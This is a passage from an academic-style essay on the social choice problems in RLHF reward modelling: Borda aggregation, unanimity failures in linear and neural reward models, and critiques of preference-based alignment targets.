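Designers of language models often use people's judgements instead of a formula like F. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare pairs of responses, and the designers fit a reward model to their choices. The reward model gives each response a score, and the designers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers response a to response b is

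1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))),

where r is the score. When annotators disagree, fitting a single score means aggregating their preferences, whether or not anyone intended to do so.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research on this problem. With enough data and no restriction on the score each response can have, the fitted scores follow the Borda rule, which ranks a response by how often people prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative. The rule respects unanimity. It also satisfies Pareto indifference if a tie counts as half a win, because two responses that every annotator finds equally good do equally well against all the others. A holistic good can therefore affect the score only through the annotators' judgements, though an annotator may judge that a literature is worth saving for its own sake.

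The influence of those judgements depends on which responses are listed. Suppose that three of five annotators prefer plan A, which saves the literature, to plan B, which doesn't, so A wins. If we add B′, a slightly worse copy of B that everyone ranks just below it, each plan is in ten comparisons. A wins six, B seven and B′ two, so B now comes first. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Ariel Procaccia and colleagues, which gives less weight to responses that have many near-duplicates.

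Comparisons also reveal little about how much people care. Halpern and colleagues explain that if each annotator makes only one comparison, a population in which everyone is indifferent can look the same as one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. A designer who wants a literature to count for exactly as much as people care about it needs better data, though in some models two comparisons per person are enough.

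In practice a reward model can't set each response's score separately, because it also has to score responses that nobody has compared. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that unanimity can fail when scores are weighted sums of fixed features of a response. Their example starts with three responses that have two features each: a is (2, 1), b is (1, 1) and c is (0, 0). Most annotators rank them a, b, c, and the rest rank them c, b, a.

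1. The comparisons support the gap between a and b exactly as much as the gap between b and c, so the best-fitting scores are evenly spaced.
2. With these features, a weighted sum is evenly spaced only if the second feature has a weight of zero.
3. Now place a near-copy beside each response, with c′ at (−0.01, 0.02). Suppose the majority judges by the sum of the two features, and the minority prefers less of the first. Everyone then prefers c′ to c.
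4. Such close copies barely change the best fit, which still relies almost entirely on the first feature. It therefore gives c′ a lower score than c.

Here the reward model goes against everyone's preference even though it contains no holistic term, because its form is too simple to fit all the comparisons at once. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, report that the published proof contains an incorrect value, but that the theorem still holds when the value is corrected.

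More flexible reward models don't automatically solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network with one hidden layer. They also show that better data can help. Under suitable assumptions, a linear reward respects unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and the distance between the two responses is the same in every comparison.

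One can also impose unanimity directly. Ge and colleagues devised a rule that fills the ranking from the top, favouring responses that win many majority contests, and never puts a response above one that everyone prefers to it. The rule assumes that a linear score can represent each annotator's ranking. Nasipuri and colleagues drop that assumption by adding a separate correction to each response's score. They find the smallest total correction that respects unanimity, along with majority preferences where these don't form a cycle. But the corrections exist only for responses in the data, so new responses get the plain linear score. A second method therefore penalises mistakes in the linear score itself. On one set of real preference data, this method violated unanimous and majority preferences 16.12% less often than an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry model.

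None of these repairs would remove the conflict in F, which comes from what F counts. They also concern unanimity among annotators, who compare texts and may be very different from the people whose lives the system affects. Hollender and Kraiczy treat principles, rather than annotators, as the voters. When designers train a system on a written constitution, for example, one principle might favour the more helpful response and another the less toxic one. If the principles are "protect literatures" and "increase total welfare", F satisfies unanimity among them, because it always ranks a state higher if it is better by both standards. Yet F ranks x above y+, even though both people are better off in y+. Proving that a reward model respects all its principles therefore does not show that it respects unanimity among people.

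Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, doesn't use a score. It searches for a policy whose responses people prefer at least half the time to those of any rival policy. This works even when preferences form a cycle, so the method gives up the transitive ranking that many of the theorems assume. But its only input is annotators' preferences, so if everyone is indifferent between x and y, it provides no basis for favouring the one with the literature.

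### Critics of preference-based targets

Other researchers think that preferences are the wrong starting point. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges the assumptions that rational agents maximise expected utility and that an AI system serving many people should satisfy an aggregate of their preferences. It proposes that systems follow normative standards that suit their social roles and that the people concerned have agreed on.

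Giving up expected utility makes Harsanyi's theorem inapplicable, but not Kaplow and Shavell's. Giving up preferences doesn't help either, because the version of weak Pareto that concerns well-being still applies. Role-based standards can avoid both theorems if they limit what a system may do and don't rank states, as with a rule that an archivist's assistant must not discard unique manuscripts. But if the agreed standard is F, the conflict returns, because two people might agree to F in advance and later both prefer the extra rice.

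*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) continues this criticism by comparing targets based on preferences with values that designers write out as text, such as a language model's constitution. A preference ranking lacks information about why someone holds a value and what it means socially, while plain text isn't tied to any account of how values are structured. The paper proposes "thick" models of value, which try to represent both this information and the structure of values. Such a model might separate someone's judgement that a literature matters from her wish to feel content about its survival, a distinction that a single utility number hides. But because it would still be a model of what people value, it wouldn't settle whether a literature should count if everyone stopped caring about it.

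Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, object to training systems on observed human behaviour before deployment. The data come from unrepresentative samples and imperfect measurements, and most of the resulting biases don't shrink as the sample grows. They also worry that such training confines AI systems to what humans find useful, but this worry is about what the systems could discover, not about whether anything is valuable apart from people. They would rather have designers choose explicit axioms, because they think people are better at stating rational axioms than at following them. A designer who took this advice could adopt F, but she would still have to choose between F and weak Pareto, which is also an axiom that most people accept as soon as they see it stated.
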